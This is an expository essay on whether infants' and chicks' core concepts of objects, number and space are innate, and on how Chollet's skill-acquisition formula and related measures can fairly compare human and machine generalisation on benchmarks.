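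To tell innate expectations from learned ones, researchers need to know what the learner has experienced. They can test newborns, who have seen almost nothing, or raise animals without the relevant experience. They can also compare premature babies with full-term ones. An ability that depends only on maturation should appear in both groups at the same age counted from conception, while one that depends on seeing should appear at the same age counted from birth. Streri and colleagues report that depth perception from two eyes, which begins at around four months, appears at the same age counted from birth. That points to experience, although they suspect that maturing brain cells are responsible.

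### Newborn infants

Vision is the most informative sense to test at birth, because a fetus can hear, touch and taste but has almost nothing to look at.

Streri and colleagues describe experiments in which newborns heard sequences of either 4 or 12 sounds while they looked at pictures of 4 or 12 objects. The objects did not move in time with the sounds, so rhythm could not link the two. The newborns looked longer at the picture when the number of objects matched the number of sounds, and did the same with 6 and 18.

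Other newborns saw a large or a small cube at various distances. The experimenters then showed them both cubes, placed so that their images on the eye were the same size. The infants looked longer at the cube whose real size was new to them, so they must have taken distance into account. In a third experiment, newborns held a small cylinder or prism without seeing it, until their grip times declined. When they saw both shapes, they looked longer at the one they had not held. This transfer from touch to sight disappears at five months and returns at six, which Streri and colleagues attribute to infants learning to coordinate their hands with their eyes.

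In early experiments, newborns did badly on a test of whether they see a rod as one object when its middle is hidden. Two theories explain this differently. According to the core-principles account in *Development of Perceptual Completion in Infancy*, infants see the rod as one object as soon as they can detect that its ends are moving. According to the constructivist account, detecting motion is only one of several things they need. Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, used stroboscopic motion, a series of still positions that a newborn's immature visual system can detect. With this motion, infants about 72 hours old saw a connected object. Valenza and Bulf (2011), in *Early development of object unity*, conclude that the ability works from birth "given the right conditions". This favours the core-principles account, but the infants could have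 learned something in three days, and much of the ability may still develop later, since newborns pass the test with only one kind of motion.

Versace and Vallortigara find the number result hard to explain by learning, since newborns have had little chance to connect sights with sounds by number. They are less confident that expectations about faces and the layout of rooms are innate. Researchers cannot keep a human baby from seeing faces and walls, and even a few hours of either might be enough to learn from. The newborn evidence is weakest for agents. Newborns look longer at objects that start moving by themselves, and at dots that move like the joints of a walking animal, but a preference for certain movements does not show that they understand goals.

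Infants' preference for helpful characters, reported in a small study, did not appear in a much larger replication. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that 14 of 16 ten-month-olds, and all 12 six-month-olds, reached for a character that had helped a climber up rather than one that had pushed it back down. The ManyBabies replication tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, of whom 567 met the conditions for inclusion. Of those who saw the social version, 49.3% chose the helper. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

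A weak preference, or one that develops later, could still exist. But the original result was almost unanimous, and psychologists had built theories of inborn morality on it. Most of the newborn experiments also used small groups, and few have been retested on this scale.

### Chicks raised in round cages and in the dark

Animal studies allow much tighter control, because researchers can decide everything an animal sees from birth or hatching until the test. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that most laboratory animals are unsuitable for this because newborn rats, pigeons and monkeys need a parent, and they can learn about objects by looking at it. Chicks, however, can walk and feed themselves within a day. They also imprint: they become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see and try to rejoin it when it disappears. Researchers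 can therefore hide the thing and watch where the chick goes.

Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara used this method to study places and objects. Earlier controlled-rearing studies of navigation had repeatedly rewarded animals at one location, so the animals could have learned about the shape of the enclosure during training. In *Inexperienced newborn chicks use geometry to spontaneously reorient*, Chiandetti, Spelke and Vallortigara removed this training. They raised 10 chicks in rectangular cages and 13 in round ones, each with a red plastic object hanging in the middle. On the fourth day, each chick stood in a rectangular arena and watched the object go behind a panel in one corner. The experimenters covered the chick, took the object away, turned the arena by 90 degrees and let the chick search. They repeated this 16 times, changing the corner between trials.

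As with the disoriented toddlers, chicks searching at random would end up at one of the two corners with the right shape half the time. Chicks raised without corners, in round cages, chose one of these two corners 59.3% of the time, about as often as chicks raised in rectangular cages (58.9%).

Chicks raised in a round cage still see a wall that meets a floor, so in a second experiment 20 chicks stayed in the dark until the test, and the arena was the first lit place they saw. They chose the two corners with the right shape on 62% of trials. This is a modest tendency, and the result only just reached statistical significance. Still, if chicks had to learn to use the shape of a room by living in rooms, neither group should have done better than chance.

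In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (2011), Chiandetti and Vallortigara tested how chicks search for hidden objects. Each chick watched a familiar object disappear, then faced two screens that differed in height, width or slant. Only one screen could have hidden the object, and the chicks consistently went to that one, even if they had never touched or pecked the object.

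Versace and Vallortigara describe a number test similar to Wynn's addition and subtraction experiments with dolls. Chicks saw four objects they had imprinted on go behind one screen and one go behind another, and then saw some move from one screen to the other. The chicks approached whichever screen now hid more objects, which required them to update both totals.

### Hidden objects that teleport

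These experiments each withheld some kind of experience. Justin Wood's laboratory went further and gave chicks experience that contradicted object permanence. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched 16 chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move them to chambers with a video screen at each end. The chambers contained no solid objects, and the food was loose grain because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape.

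Eight chicks spent four days with one virtual object that moved around an empty virtual room, so they never saw one thing pass behind another. In the test, two screens rose from the floor. Then either the object moved behind a screen, or a screen moved to the centre, covered the object and carried it back to the side. A chick started a new trial whenever it approached its object, and each chick completed 1,351 trials on average. In the first minute after the object disappeared, all eight spent more time near the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven did so when the screen had moved. The preference faded in the second minute.

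The other eight chicks saw an object go behind one of two screens thousands of times. For four of them, it always reappeared from behind the same screen, and for the other four, it always reappeared from behind the opposite one, as if it had teleported. Both patterns were perfectly predictable, so a flexible learner could have learned either. In the test, the screens stayed up, and the chicks had to choose where to wait. All eight waited longer by the screen the object had gone behind. The four that had always seen it reappear from behind the opposite screen behaved almost exactly like the others.

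Wood and colleagues conclude that the expectation is an inductive bias that forms before hatching. They suggest that spontaneous activity in the retina and the way brain cells strengthen their connections could together train the visual system on something like objects before it has seen any. Long before an animal's eyes open, waves of this activity cross its retina, each a connected patch that moves along an unbroken path, as an object does. Brain cells strengthen their connections when they fire in close succession, which favours things that continue over time. An early critical period, after which the system becomes hard to change, might then fix the result in place.

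If this is right, an expectation could be both learned and innate. The brain would learn it from signals it produced itself, but the expectation would still be innate by the definition used here, because the animal would not have learned it from experience of objects.

A different explanation needs no knowledge of objects. *woods new preprint on object permanence*, an informal commentary on the experiment, suggests that an ancient part of the brain keeps track of where something worth approaching was last seen and steers the animal there. This circuit would have evolved for a world without teleportation, and experience might not change it. The test does not rule this out, because the last visible movement always led to the correct screen, so a chick that simply went towards that movement would have passed. Chiandetti's test with screens of different sizes is harder to explain this way, because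 the chick had to take account of what each screen could hide.

Other work from Wood's laboratory shows that chicks need certain kinds of experience. They can develop object permanence without seeing objects hidden and revealed, but Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019), in *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, found that chicks failed to develop it if the object they grew up with visibly jumped from place to place. The experiment can't show whether smooth motion teaches chicks something or jumpy motion disrupts a system that would otherwise have developed on its own.

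Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, found that recognising an object from new angles also depends on experience. Eleven chicks spent a week with a virtual object that had colour and shading, and 12 others spent a week with a moving line drawing of one. All 11 in the first group later recognised their object from new viewpoints. The line-drawing group performed at chance overall after more than 100 hours of exposure, and only four of the 12 chicks did better than chance. Human adults recognise line drawings easily, so part of what looks like a basic grasp of shape seems to depend on having first seen objects with colour and shading.

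### How far chicks speak for people

Wood and Wood argue that chicks are a good model for human development because birds and mammals process what they see through circuits with similar cell types, connections and functions, although the circuits are arranged differently. Chiandetti and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their results "do not bear directly" on human development and show only that at least one kind of animal can use geometry without having learned to.

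The main difficulty in applying results from chicks to human infants is that birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 300 million years and begin life very differently. A chick that can't find its mother on the first day may die, so natural selection strongly favours innate abilities that help it find her. A human infant can't move around by itself for months, and adults come to it. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the rigidity seen in chicks may not hold in animals that mature slowly and learn flexibly.

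Some chick results have also been hard to reproduce. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, tried to repeat a finding that inexperienced chicks prefer slowly rotating objects, and in several versions of the experiment found a strong preference for fast ones. Wood's own laboratory automated an earlier test of whether newborn chicks learn which shapes tend to follow one another, collected more than 250 times as much data per chick, and found no sign of the ability in any of them. Running thousands of trials measures each chick's behaviour precisely, but it can't show whether a result depends on one laboratory's screens and software. The teleportation result comes from four chicks tested in one such set-up.

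The chick studies refute a general argument against innate concepts, that a brain cannot have expectations about hidden objects unless it has watched objects being hidden. They make it more plausible that people have such expectations innately, but do not establish it. The case for innateness in people is strongest where chicks and human newborns succeed at similar tasks, as they do with number and partly hidden objects.

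### Accounts based on learning

Most of Spelke's critics accept that infants are born with some mental structure. Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a British developmental psychologist, argued for neuroconstructivism, the view that infants begin with slight biases in what they attend to and how they process it, and that specialised systems form during development. For example, newborn babies, and chicks that have never seen a face, prefer patterns with two spots above and one below. A widely held explanation is that this crude preference only directs the infant's attention, and a separate learning process then builds detailed knowledge of real faces.

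Some of Karmiloff-Smith's evidence came from people with genetic disorders. Adults with Williams syndrome speak relatively well but are poor with numbers, and some researchers took this to mean that one innate module was intact and another damaged. In 1999 Karmiloff-Smith's group tested infants with the syndrome and found the reverse pattern, with the infants doing well at telling small numbers of things apart but poorly at language. An adult's pattern of strengths is therefore a poor guide to the abilities that person had in infancy. The finding counts less against Spelke's theory, which relies on studies of infants and animals rather than adults with disorders. The infant test also used only two or three items, which Spelke's account assigns to the object system, so the infants and the adults may have been using different abilities.

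Linda Smith and Esther Thelen, of Indiana University, developed a dynamic-systems account, in which the body, the task and recent events together produce behaviour, without a stored concept controlling it. Their best-known example is an error Piaget discovered. An infant of eight to ten months finds a toy several times at one place, A, then watches someone hide it at another, B, and still reaches to A. Piaget thought the infant did not yet understand that objects exist independently of the infant's own actions. In 1999 Smith, Thelen and colleagues reported that infants make the same error when there is no toy and the experimenter only draws attention to one lid or the other. The error largely disappeared when someone stood the infant up before the switch to B. They proposed that the memory of earlier reaches causes the error, and that a change of posture disrupts this memory.

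This result undermines Piaget's reason for thinking that infants lack object permanence, so in one way it helps the nativist case. But it is also a reason not to infer a belief from any single behaviour, and that applies equally to a long look or a chick's choice of screen.

Direct evidence shows that infants can learn about hidden motion quickly. Scott Johnson and colleagues reported in 2003 that four-month-olds who watched a ball pass behind a barrier seldom looked ahead to where it would reappear, while six-month-olds often did. After about two minutes of watching the ball move with no barrier, four-month-olds looked ahead about as often as the older group. If infants can learn this much in two minutes, they can learn a great deal from two months of ordinary experience. But they may have learned so fast because they already assumed that the ball continued to exist while hidden.

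In a commentary on Spelke's 2024 précis, the vision scientist Brian Scholl suggested that some core knowledge may just be ordinary visual perception and attention, in which case infants would need no separate system of concepts. Other commentators doubted that experience affects core knowledge as little as Spelke says. Among the Mundurucu, an indigenous people of the Amazon, those who have been to school distinguish approximate quantities more precisely than those who have not. General learning also has some built-in content. Rats readily connect a taste with later sickness and a light or sound with an electric shock, but they have trouble connecting a taste with a shock, or a light or sound with sickness.

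The proposal closest to machine learning came in 2024 from the neuroscientists Rhodri Cusack and Christine Charvet and the AI researcher Marc'Aurelio Ranzato. People usually explain the long helplessness of human infants by saying that mothers must give birth while the baby's brain is still very immature. The three lined up the stages of brain development across species and found that human brains are not especially immature at birth compared with those of animals that become independent much sooner. Infant brain scans also show patterns of connection and activity that resemble an adult's in many ways. They therefore looked for another explanation of the helplessness.

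Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet propose that infants spend their first months doing something like pretraining, building general representations that later make learning fast and flexible. A baby who can't yet act could still be learning a great deal by watching and listening.

The proposal explains why a brain that is fairly mature at birth produces so little useful behaviour, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. An analogy with machines can't show that infants learn the concepts of object or agent from scratch, and the newborn results suggest that some structure exists before training starts. A well-organised brain at birth is equally consistent with innate concepts and with a good learning system. If infants do acquire their concepts by pretraining, though, the third step of the argument about benchmarks becomes weaker, because people and language models would both learn quickly as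 a result of long general training and would differ mainly in the amount and kind of data.

### How much a genome can specify

Genetics limits what could be innate. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the size of the human genome with the information needed to wire a brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. To specify where one connection goes means picking out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes about 37 bits. A complete wiring list would therefore need

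10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter were devoted to the brain. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck.

Zador's calculation rules out a brain whose every connection is specified in the genes, and any large store of innate facts that would require such a list. Innate concepts remain possible because a short rule can organise many connections. For example, the rule "connect each cell to its near neighbours" stays the same length however many cells there are. Zador concluded that much of what animals do is innate, and that evolution has had to find compact rules for building brains that either work at once or learn very quickly.

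Zador and colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks, publishing the results in 2024. They gave every unit in a network a short label and trained a second, much smaller network to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two units it joined. The smaller network represented the genome. This method compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the rebuilt network, before any training of its own, sometimes performed almost as well as the fully trained original. On complex problems, the compressed networks also transferred better to new tasks, apparently because compression had discarded details that mattered only for the old task.

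These models show that a small code can carry a useful innate ability. They don't show that human genes carry one for objects or agents, because in the experiment ordinary training had found the solution before the compression began. The retinal waves that Wood and colleagues describe would need even less code. Genes that produce moving patches of activity, and a rule for learning from them, could bias a brain towards lasting objects without containing a description of an object. If the chick results are right, a chicken's genome, which is about a third the size of a human's, is large enough to produce such a bias.

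### What the argument about benchmarks needs

The evidence for innateness is strongest for the expectation that objects persist and for a sense of approximate number. It is reasonable for the shape of surroundings, though that evidence comes mainly from chicks, and weak for the expectation that agents have goals. A benchmark for adults doesn't depend on whether these concepts are innate, because it only requires that people have them by the time they take the test.

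Whether core concepts are innate or learned affects comparisons of how much experience people and machines have needed. A 20-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours. If core concepts are innate, none of that time went into acquiring them, and a machine that learns them from data has done something people never had to do. If infants learn them, some of that time is the human counterpart of pretraining, and a fair comparison has to count those hours. Evolution complicates the count, because innate concepts developed through trial and error over millions of generations.

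Innateness would also help test designers, because they can assume that nearly everyone has an innate, stable concept to much the same degree. If experience builds or sharpens a concept, as schooling seems to do for approximate number, they have to check that the people and machines they compare have it.

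## Measuring generalisation when people and machines start with different knowledge

A fair comparison of learners must account for what each one started with, what it learned from experience and how much it had to work out for itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet tries to combine all three in one formula. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning the skill a system gains relative to its priors and experience, with more credit for tasks that require stronger generalisation.

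### How developers buy skill

Developers have used both priors and data to give programs skill, in Chollet's sense. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from human intelligence tests, but only because its programmer had worked out how to solve them and coded the method.

OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, got its skill from training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

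Chollet accepted that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise strongly, but not that beating people at a game could show it.

### Which priors a test should equalise

Chollet distinguishes three kinds of human prior. He ignores one of them, reflexes such as a newborn's grip on whatever touches its palm, because they matter only to someone building an artificial human body.

François Chollet uses the term "meta-learning priors" for habits of learning, such as assuming that the world is continuous in space and time and that complicated things are built from simpler parts. A test should not equalise these priors between people and machines, because they are what it is meant to measure.

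The remaining factor is knowledge about the world. A system that starts with less of it needs more experience, even if it learns equally well.

Chollet admits in a footnote that the categories overlap. For example, the brain's system for navigating in two dimensions could count as knowledge about space or as a specialised way of learning. The expectation that objects persist is also hard to classify. Chollet lists continuity in space and time as a learning habit and the persistence of objects as knowledge, while Spelke's principle of continuity covers both. It is unclear whether building this expectation into a machine makes the test fair or supplies part of the ability being tested.

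### The formula

Chollet attributes intelligence to the system that learns and skill to the program it produces. During training, the system is given situations, responds and gets feedback, and after each step it writes a new "skill program" for the task. The test uses the last of these programs, with no further learning by the system.

For tasks where a system only has to reach a set level of skill, its intelligence is:

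I = average over T of { ω(T) · θ(T) · Σ over C of [ p(C) · GD(T, C) ÷ (P(T) + E(T, C)) ] }

The symbols have these meanings:

- T is a task. The average covers the system's scope, which is the set of tasks that the tester values and the system is able to learn.
- θ(T) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω(T) is the value the tester places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, the full sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training. The sum includes only curricula that lead the system to a solution, each weighted by its probability p(C). A system that learns a task only half the time therefore gets only part of the credit.
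- GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience.

Chollet defines the last three using algorithmic complexity. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, R the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations, and B the system before training. At training step t, the system is Bₜ and it receives data dₜ. Then:

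GD = H(S | R, B) ÷ H(S)

P = [H(S) − H(S | B)] ÷ H(S)

E = Σ over t of [H(S | Bₜ) − H(S | Bₜ, dₜ)] ÷ H(S)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when someone has both the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training data. (Chollet's wording describes it as the share that these explain, but his equation gives the share they leave unexplained, and the rest of his argument fits the equation.)

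He illustrates the idea with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". One of the simplest rules that fit is "true if greater than zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule fails. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would be right. The example shows only that choosing the shortest rule that fits past data can discard information that later matters. It doesn't show that simple rules generalise badly, because it is just as easy to invent a case where the short rule predicts correctly and the longer program doesn't.

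Priors are the share of the solution present in the system at the start. Only relevant knowledge counts, so memorising an encyclopedia barely lowers a system's score on a task the encyclopedia doesn't help with.

A system's experience is the relevant information in its training data that is new to it at each step. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in the first 10 steps of a 100-step curriculum, the remaining 90 add nothing to its experience. All 100 steps count for a slower learner that needs the whole curriculum.

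Suppose that two systems are certain to learn the same task, reach the same skill and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. System A starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2. System B starts with priors of 0.9 and needs experience of 0.1. The last part of the formula gives:

A: 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2.0

B: 0.6 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.6

The two systems have the same test score, and B needed less practice to reach it. The formula still gives A a rating more than three times as high, because B began with most of the answer.

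These numbers are only an illustration, because the three quantities depend on each other in the formal definitions. Generalisation difficulty depends on what the system already knows, so if B starts with 90% of the solution, its difficulty can't be much more than 0.1. Its ratio is then at most about 0.1 ÷ 1.0, or 0.1. Prior knowledge therefore lowers a system's rating twice, by increasing the denominator and reducing the numerator. A system that can already do the task gets almost no credit for it. Chollet intends this because he thinks intelligence must involve learning.

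### Rules for a fair test

The formula can in principle compare systems with different priors, because it reduces priors to a number. Chollet thinks measuring that number would generally be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. His rules for doing this are:

- The test should list every prior it assumes.
- The tasks should require no acquired knowledge. This excludes language, learned symbols such as arrows, concepts such as "cat", and games that people may have practised, such as chess.
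- Testers should not use it on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes.
- Testers should treat systems with fewer priors as being at a disadvantage.

Chollet takes his list of priors from an earlier version of core knowledge with four systems, which cover objects, agents, number and geometry. His conditions on experience are that neither the system nor its developers should know the test tasks in advance, and that nobody should be able to generate unlimited practice material. All the people and systems being compared must be able to reach the chosen level of skill, and the comparison is of how much experience each needs to reach it. Chollet does not consider comparing the highest skill each can achieve to be a comparison of intelligence.

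The rule against acquired knowledge applies to the tasks, so people still bring such knowledge to the test. The rule makes an adult's experience with pictures and games less useful, but only experiments can establish how much less.

### Where pretrained models fit

The last two rules assume that a tester can tell whether a system has more or fewer priors than the test requires. A pretrained model may have more in some areas and fewer in others, in which case one rule excludes it and the other admits it with a handicap. For example, its training text covers geometry, programming and puzzle games far beyond anything an infant knows, yet it may fail to recognise a row of grey squares as a wall.

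Read strictly, Chollet's rules exclude almost every model researchers now want to test. His formula is less strict because it counts only relevant knowledge, but nobody knows how to measure which parts of a model's pretraining are relevant to a new puzzle.

The formula also leaves open whether pretraining is a prior or experience. If the count starts after pretraining, only what the model retained belongs in P. If it starts earlier, that material belongs in E, and the total may be much larger because E also includes the repetition a slow learner needed.

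General training can reduce how much training a model needs to learn a new skill. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes models trained without examples of a particular skill, such as a rule in a board game. Researchers then restored the examples and measured how much more training the models needed to learn the skill. In Othello, a player with no legal move must pass, and models that hadn't been taught this rule learned it within about eight training steps.

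The researchers also compared 207 runs that began with models scoring near the bottom on the missing skill. The scores correctly predicted which of two runs would need more training in 53% of pairs, little better than chance. A measure based on the models' general progress was right in 85% of pairs. These results come from narrow tasks, but they show that two models can score equally badly on a skill while one is much closer to learning it.

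### How the same score can be too high or too low

A test score measures only the skill reached, which is one term in Chollet's formula. Treating the score as a measure of generalisation leads to two opposite errors.

A score overstates generalisation when training has covered the space of possible tasks. The simplest program that solves the training puzzles will then also solve the test puzzles, so generalisation difficulty is close to zero even if the score is 100%.

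A score understates generalisation when the task arrives in a form the machine can't parse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts at ls20 are a possible example, since it needed far fewer actions when it was given the board as a picture rather than a table of numbers. Chollet's formula doesn't capture this difference. A short program can turn the table into the picture, so the two contain almost the same information in terms of algorithmic complexity. E is defined by what an ideal learner could extract from the data, so it is nearly the same for both. The formula therefore treats a machine that can't read the table as if it had received the information and failed to learn from it.

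The formula does not measure how much computation a system uses. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines a system's "grasp" of a task as the performance it can reach with different amounts of computation when the information it may receive is fixed. A system with poor grasp may still succeed by "grind", which means using much more computation.

One of Sunehag's examples is a search for a hidden string of ones and zeros, using a program that checks whether a given string is the right one. If the string has 20 digits, the search can take up to 2²⁰ tests, or 1,048,576. Revealing the first 10 digits cuts the maximum to 1,024. Yet the string's algorithmic complexity, given the checking program, was tiny from the start, because a short program can try every possibility and algorithmic complexity doesn't depend on how long that program runs. A clear picture of a game board can likewise save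 a great deal of work while adding almost no algorithmic information.

The way a test is presented is one of several things that can hide an ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows it lacks the ability under test. In one study the paper describes, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

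The amount of computation a model may use before answering also affects its score. The same model can fail a mathematics problem when its reasoning is limited and solve it when allowed to reason for longer. A network can also contain a general method for a task and still get answers wrong because memorised answers interfere with that method.

It can be hard to tell whether a test overstates or understates a model's ability to generalise. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that a language model matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used an alphabet in a scrambled order, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, which would mean that the original scores were too high. Webb's group replied that the new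 scores were too low, because a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool. The scrambled puzzles were both less familiar and required more counting, so either explanation could account for the drop. A better test would vary familiarity and counting separately.

Both errors can also affect a single score. A model may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles and still misread many of the grids, in which case the errors partly cancel out. We therefore cannot tell from a model's extensive pretraining alone whether its score is too high or too low.

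### From missing infant concepts to weak learning

People who argue that a model must have little general ability to learn because it lacks an infant's concepts also need to show that nothing else can do the job those concepts do for people.

Taken by itself, however, Chollet's formula rates the system with less prior knowledge as more intelligent when two systems reach the same skill with the same experience. With difficulty at 0.6 and experience at 0.2, a system with priors of 0.4 gets 0.6 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or 1.0, and a system with priors of 0.1 gets 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2.0. With difficulty held fixed, missing concepts lower the rating only if they increase the experience needed by more than they reduce the priors. The second system would get a lower rating than the first if it needed experience of more than 0.5.

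Chollet predicts that a system without innate human knowledge would be at a "critical disadvantage" in turning experience into skill at human tasks. This is an empirical claim that could hold for some tasks, such as video games, but not for others, such as algebra.

Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the related mistake of treating any difference from the human method as evidence that a machine's solution isn't general. They imagine a model that adds numbers by a method no person uses. If the method works for any numbers, the model can add, however little the method resembles human thinking. A model that has only memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it will fail on sums outside the table.

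Human performance must also be described accurately. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, researchers may dismiss a person's grammatical slip as tiredness but take a model's slip as proof that it doesn't know the rule. A fair comparison treats both errors the same way and uses scores from people who took the test under the same conditions as the model.

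The argument from missing concepts still gives some reason for suspicion. If a machine reaches a human score without the concepts that people are thought to rely on, it must have used something else, which may have been a memorised shortcut.

### Whether anyone can calculate the measure

No general procedure can calculate algorithmic complexity. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no program can even estimate it to within a fixed margin of error. Ordinary compression software can give an upper limit on the length of the shortest program. But Chollet's terms are ratios and differences of such lengths, and dividing one upper limit by another can overestimate or underestimate the true ratio.

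Another problem is that generalisation difficulty depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language alters each complexity by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore because it matters little for long strings. But Gurevich shows that the constant can greatly change a ratio. Suppose the two lengths that make up generalisation difficulty are 1 and 100, giving a ratio of 0.01. In a language that adds a million to both, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from requiring hardly any generalisation to requiring nearly the maximum.

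His example uses a deliberately awkward language, and he accepts that researchers could in principle agree on a sensible one. Even then, they could not calculate the result. He concludes that the mathematics motivates Chollet's approach but that the approach doesn't really rest on it. This fits Chollet's own benchmark, which came without any figure for the generalisation difficulty of its tasks. Chollet planned to estimate difficulty from how well people did on them.

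The distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it still holds without the mathematics. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents improved at chess, Go and Hex through experience, and estimates the cost of reaching 90% of each agent's eventual improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gained only 57. Fable 5 nevertheless reached the highest level of performance, so a ranking by final skill would put it first even though it learned less efficiently than GPT-5.6 Sol.

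This is a practical substitute for only part of Chollet's measure. Dollar costs depend on what companies charge, and the experiment didn't equalise what the models knew about board games beforehand. GPT-5.6 Sol may learn more efficiently in general, or its pretraining may have prepared it better for these games.

Any measure of efficiency also depends on the level of skill the learner has to reach. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) imagines one student who learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90% of a subject, and another who starts slowly but is faster from then on. Chollet sets the level of skill in advance, which makes the comparison between them definite, but a different level could reverse the result.

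Chen also objects that children learn better than adults, so defining intelligence as learning efficiency would imply that intelligence declines with age. This is a good reason to doubt that Chollet's definition captures everything people mean by intelligence, and Chollet denies that it is the one true definition. The objection matters less for the dispute about machines, which concerns how well a system copes with something new.

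### Human tasks or all possible tasks

Chollet limits the scope of his measure to tasks that matter to people, and he uses human priors. He defends both choices by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. Fitness is general in the sense that a fit person can run, swim and climb, but no human body can cope with the surface of Venus. He argues that human thinking is also both broad and specialised, and that an absolute scale of intelligence makes no more sense than an absolute scale of fitness.

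The main alternative tries to remove the human reference point. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent acts in an environment, receives observations and earns rewards that total no more than 1. Its universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment of 10 bits counts eight times as much as one of 13 bits. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

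In Legg and Hutter's examples, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple agent that records which actions earned rewards after which observations gets a higher score, since many environments contain regularities it can exploit.

Their measure is also impossible to calculate exactly, although Legg and Veness (2011) offer a way to approximate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, because the measure gives simpler environments more weight, the score depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to justify this weighting.

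Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that scores on the measure depend on the choice of reference machine, in effect the programming language that determines which environments count as simple. In one construction, the environment behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives it no further reward once it departs from that policy. If the language makes this environment very simple, the policy becomes close to the best available, however silly it is otherwise. They prove that, with suitable languages, any computable policy can score close to the maximum, and that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original language, can score close to the minimum.

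Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, therefore depends on a choice of programming language instead of a human reference point. Chollet's human reference point is at least easy to explain and debate. Universal intelligence is also less useful for detecting skill that comes from built-in knowledge or extensive training rather than generalisation, because it places no limits on how an agent works inside. An agent with good responses already stored would score as well as one that had to work them out.

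A low score on a test built around human priors shows that a machine is poor at learning tasks that suit people. The machine may still be good at learning other kinds of tasks.

### The cost of evolution

Chollet counts what people inherit from evolution as priors, but does not count the evolutionary search that produced it. He argues that evolution could not have supplied much, because it is slow and highly selective and can encode in genes only facts about the world that affect survival and stay true for a very long time. His argument and Zador's calculation about the size of the genome both support the view that innate human knowledge is compact.

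A short answer can take a lot of work to find, as in Sunehag's search for a hidden string, where the answer is only 20 digits long but may take a million tests to discover. Sunehag uses the term "acquisition depth" for the work needed to produce a system with a given ability from some earlier state. That work includes the evolution of the brain for a human infant and pretraining for a language model.

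Whether a comparison is fair depends on where we start counting each side's experience. Comparing a newborn with an untrained network leaves out evolution but includes the machine's general training. Comparing an adult with a pretrained model leaves out both the person's earlier history and the model's pretraining. Counting from the very beginning would add evolution to the human total and part of it to the machine's, since people designed the network and wrote most of the text it learned from.

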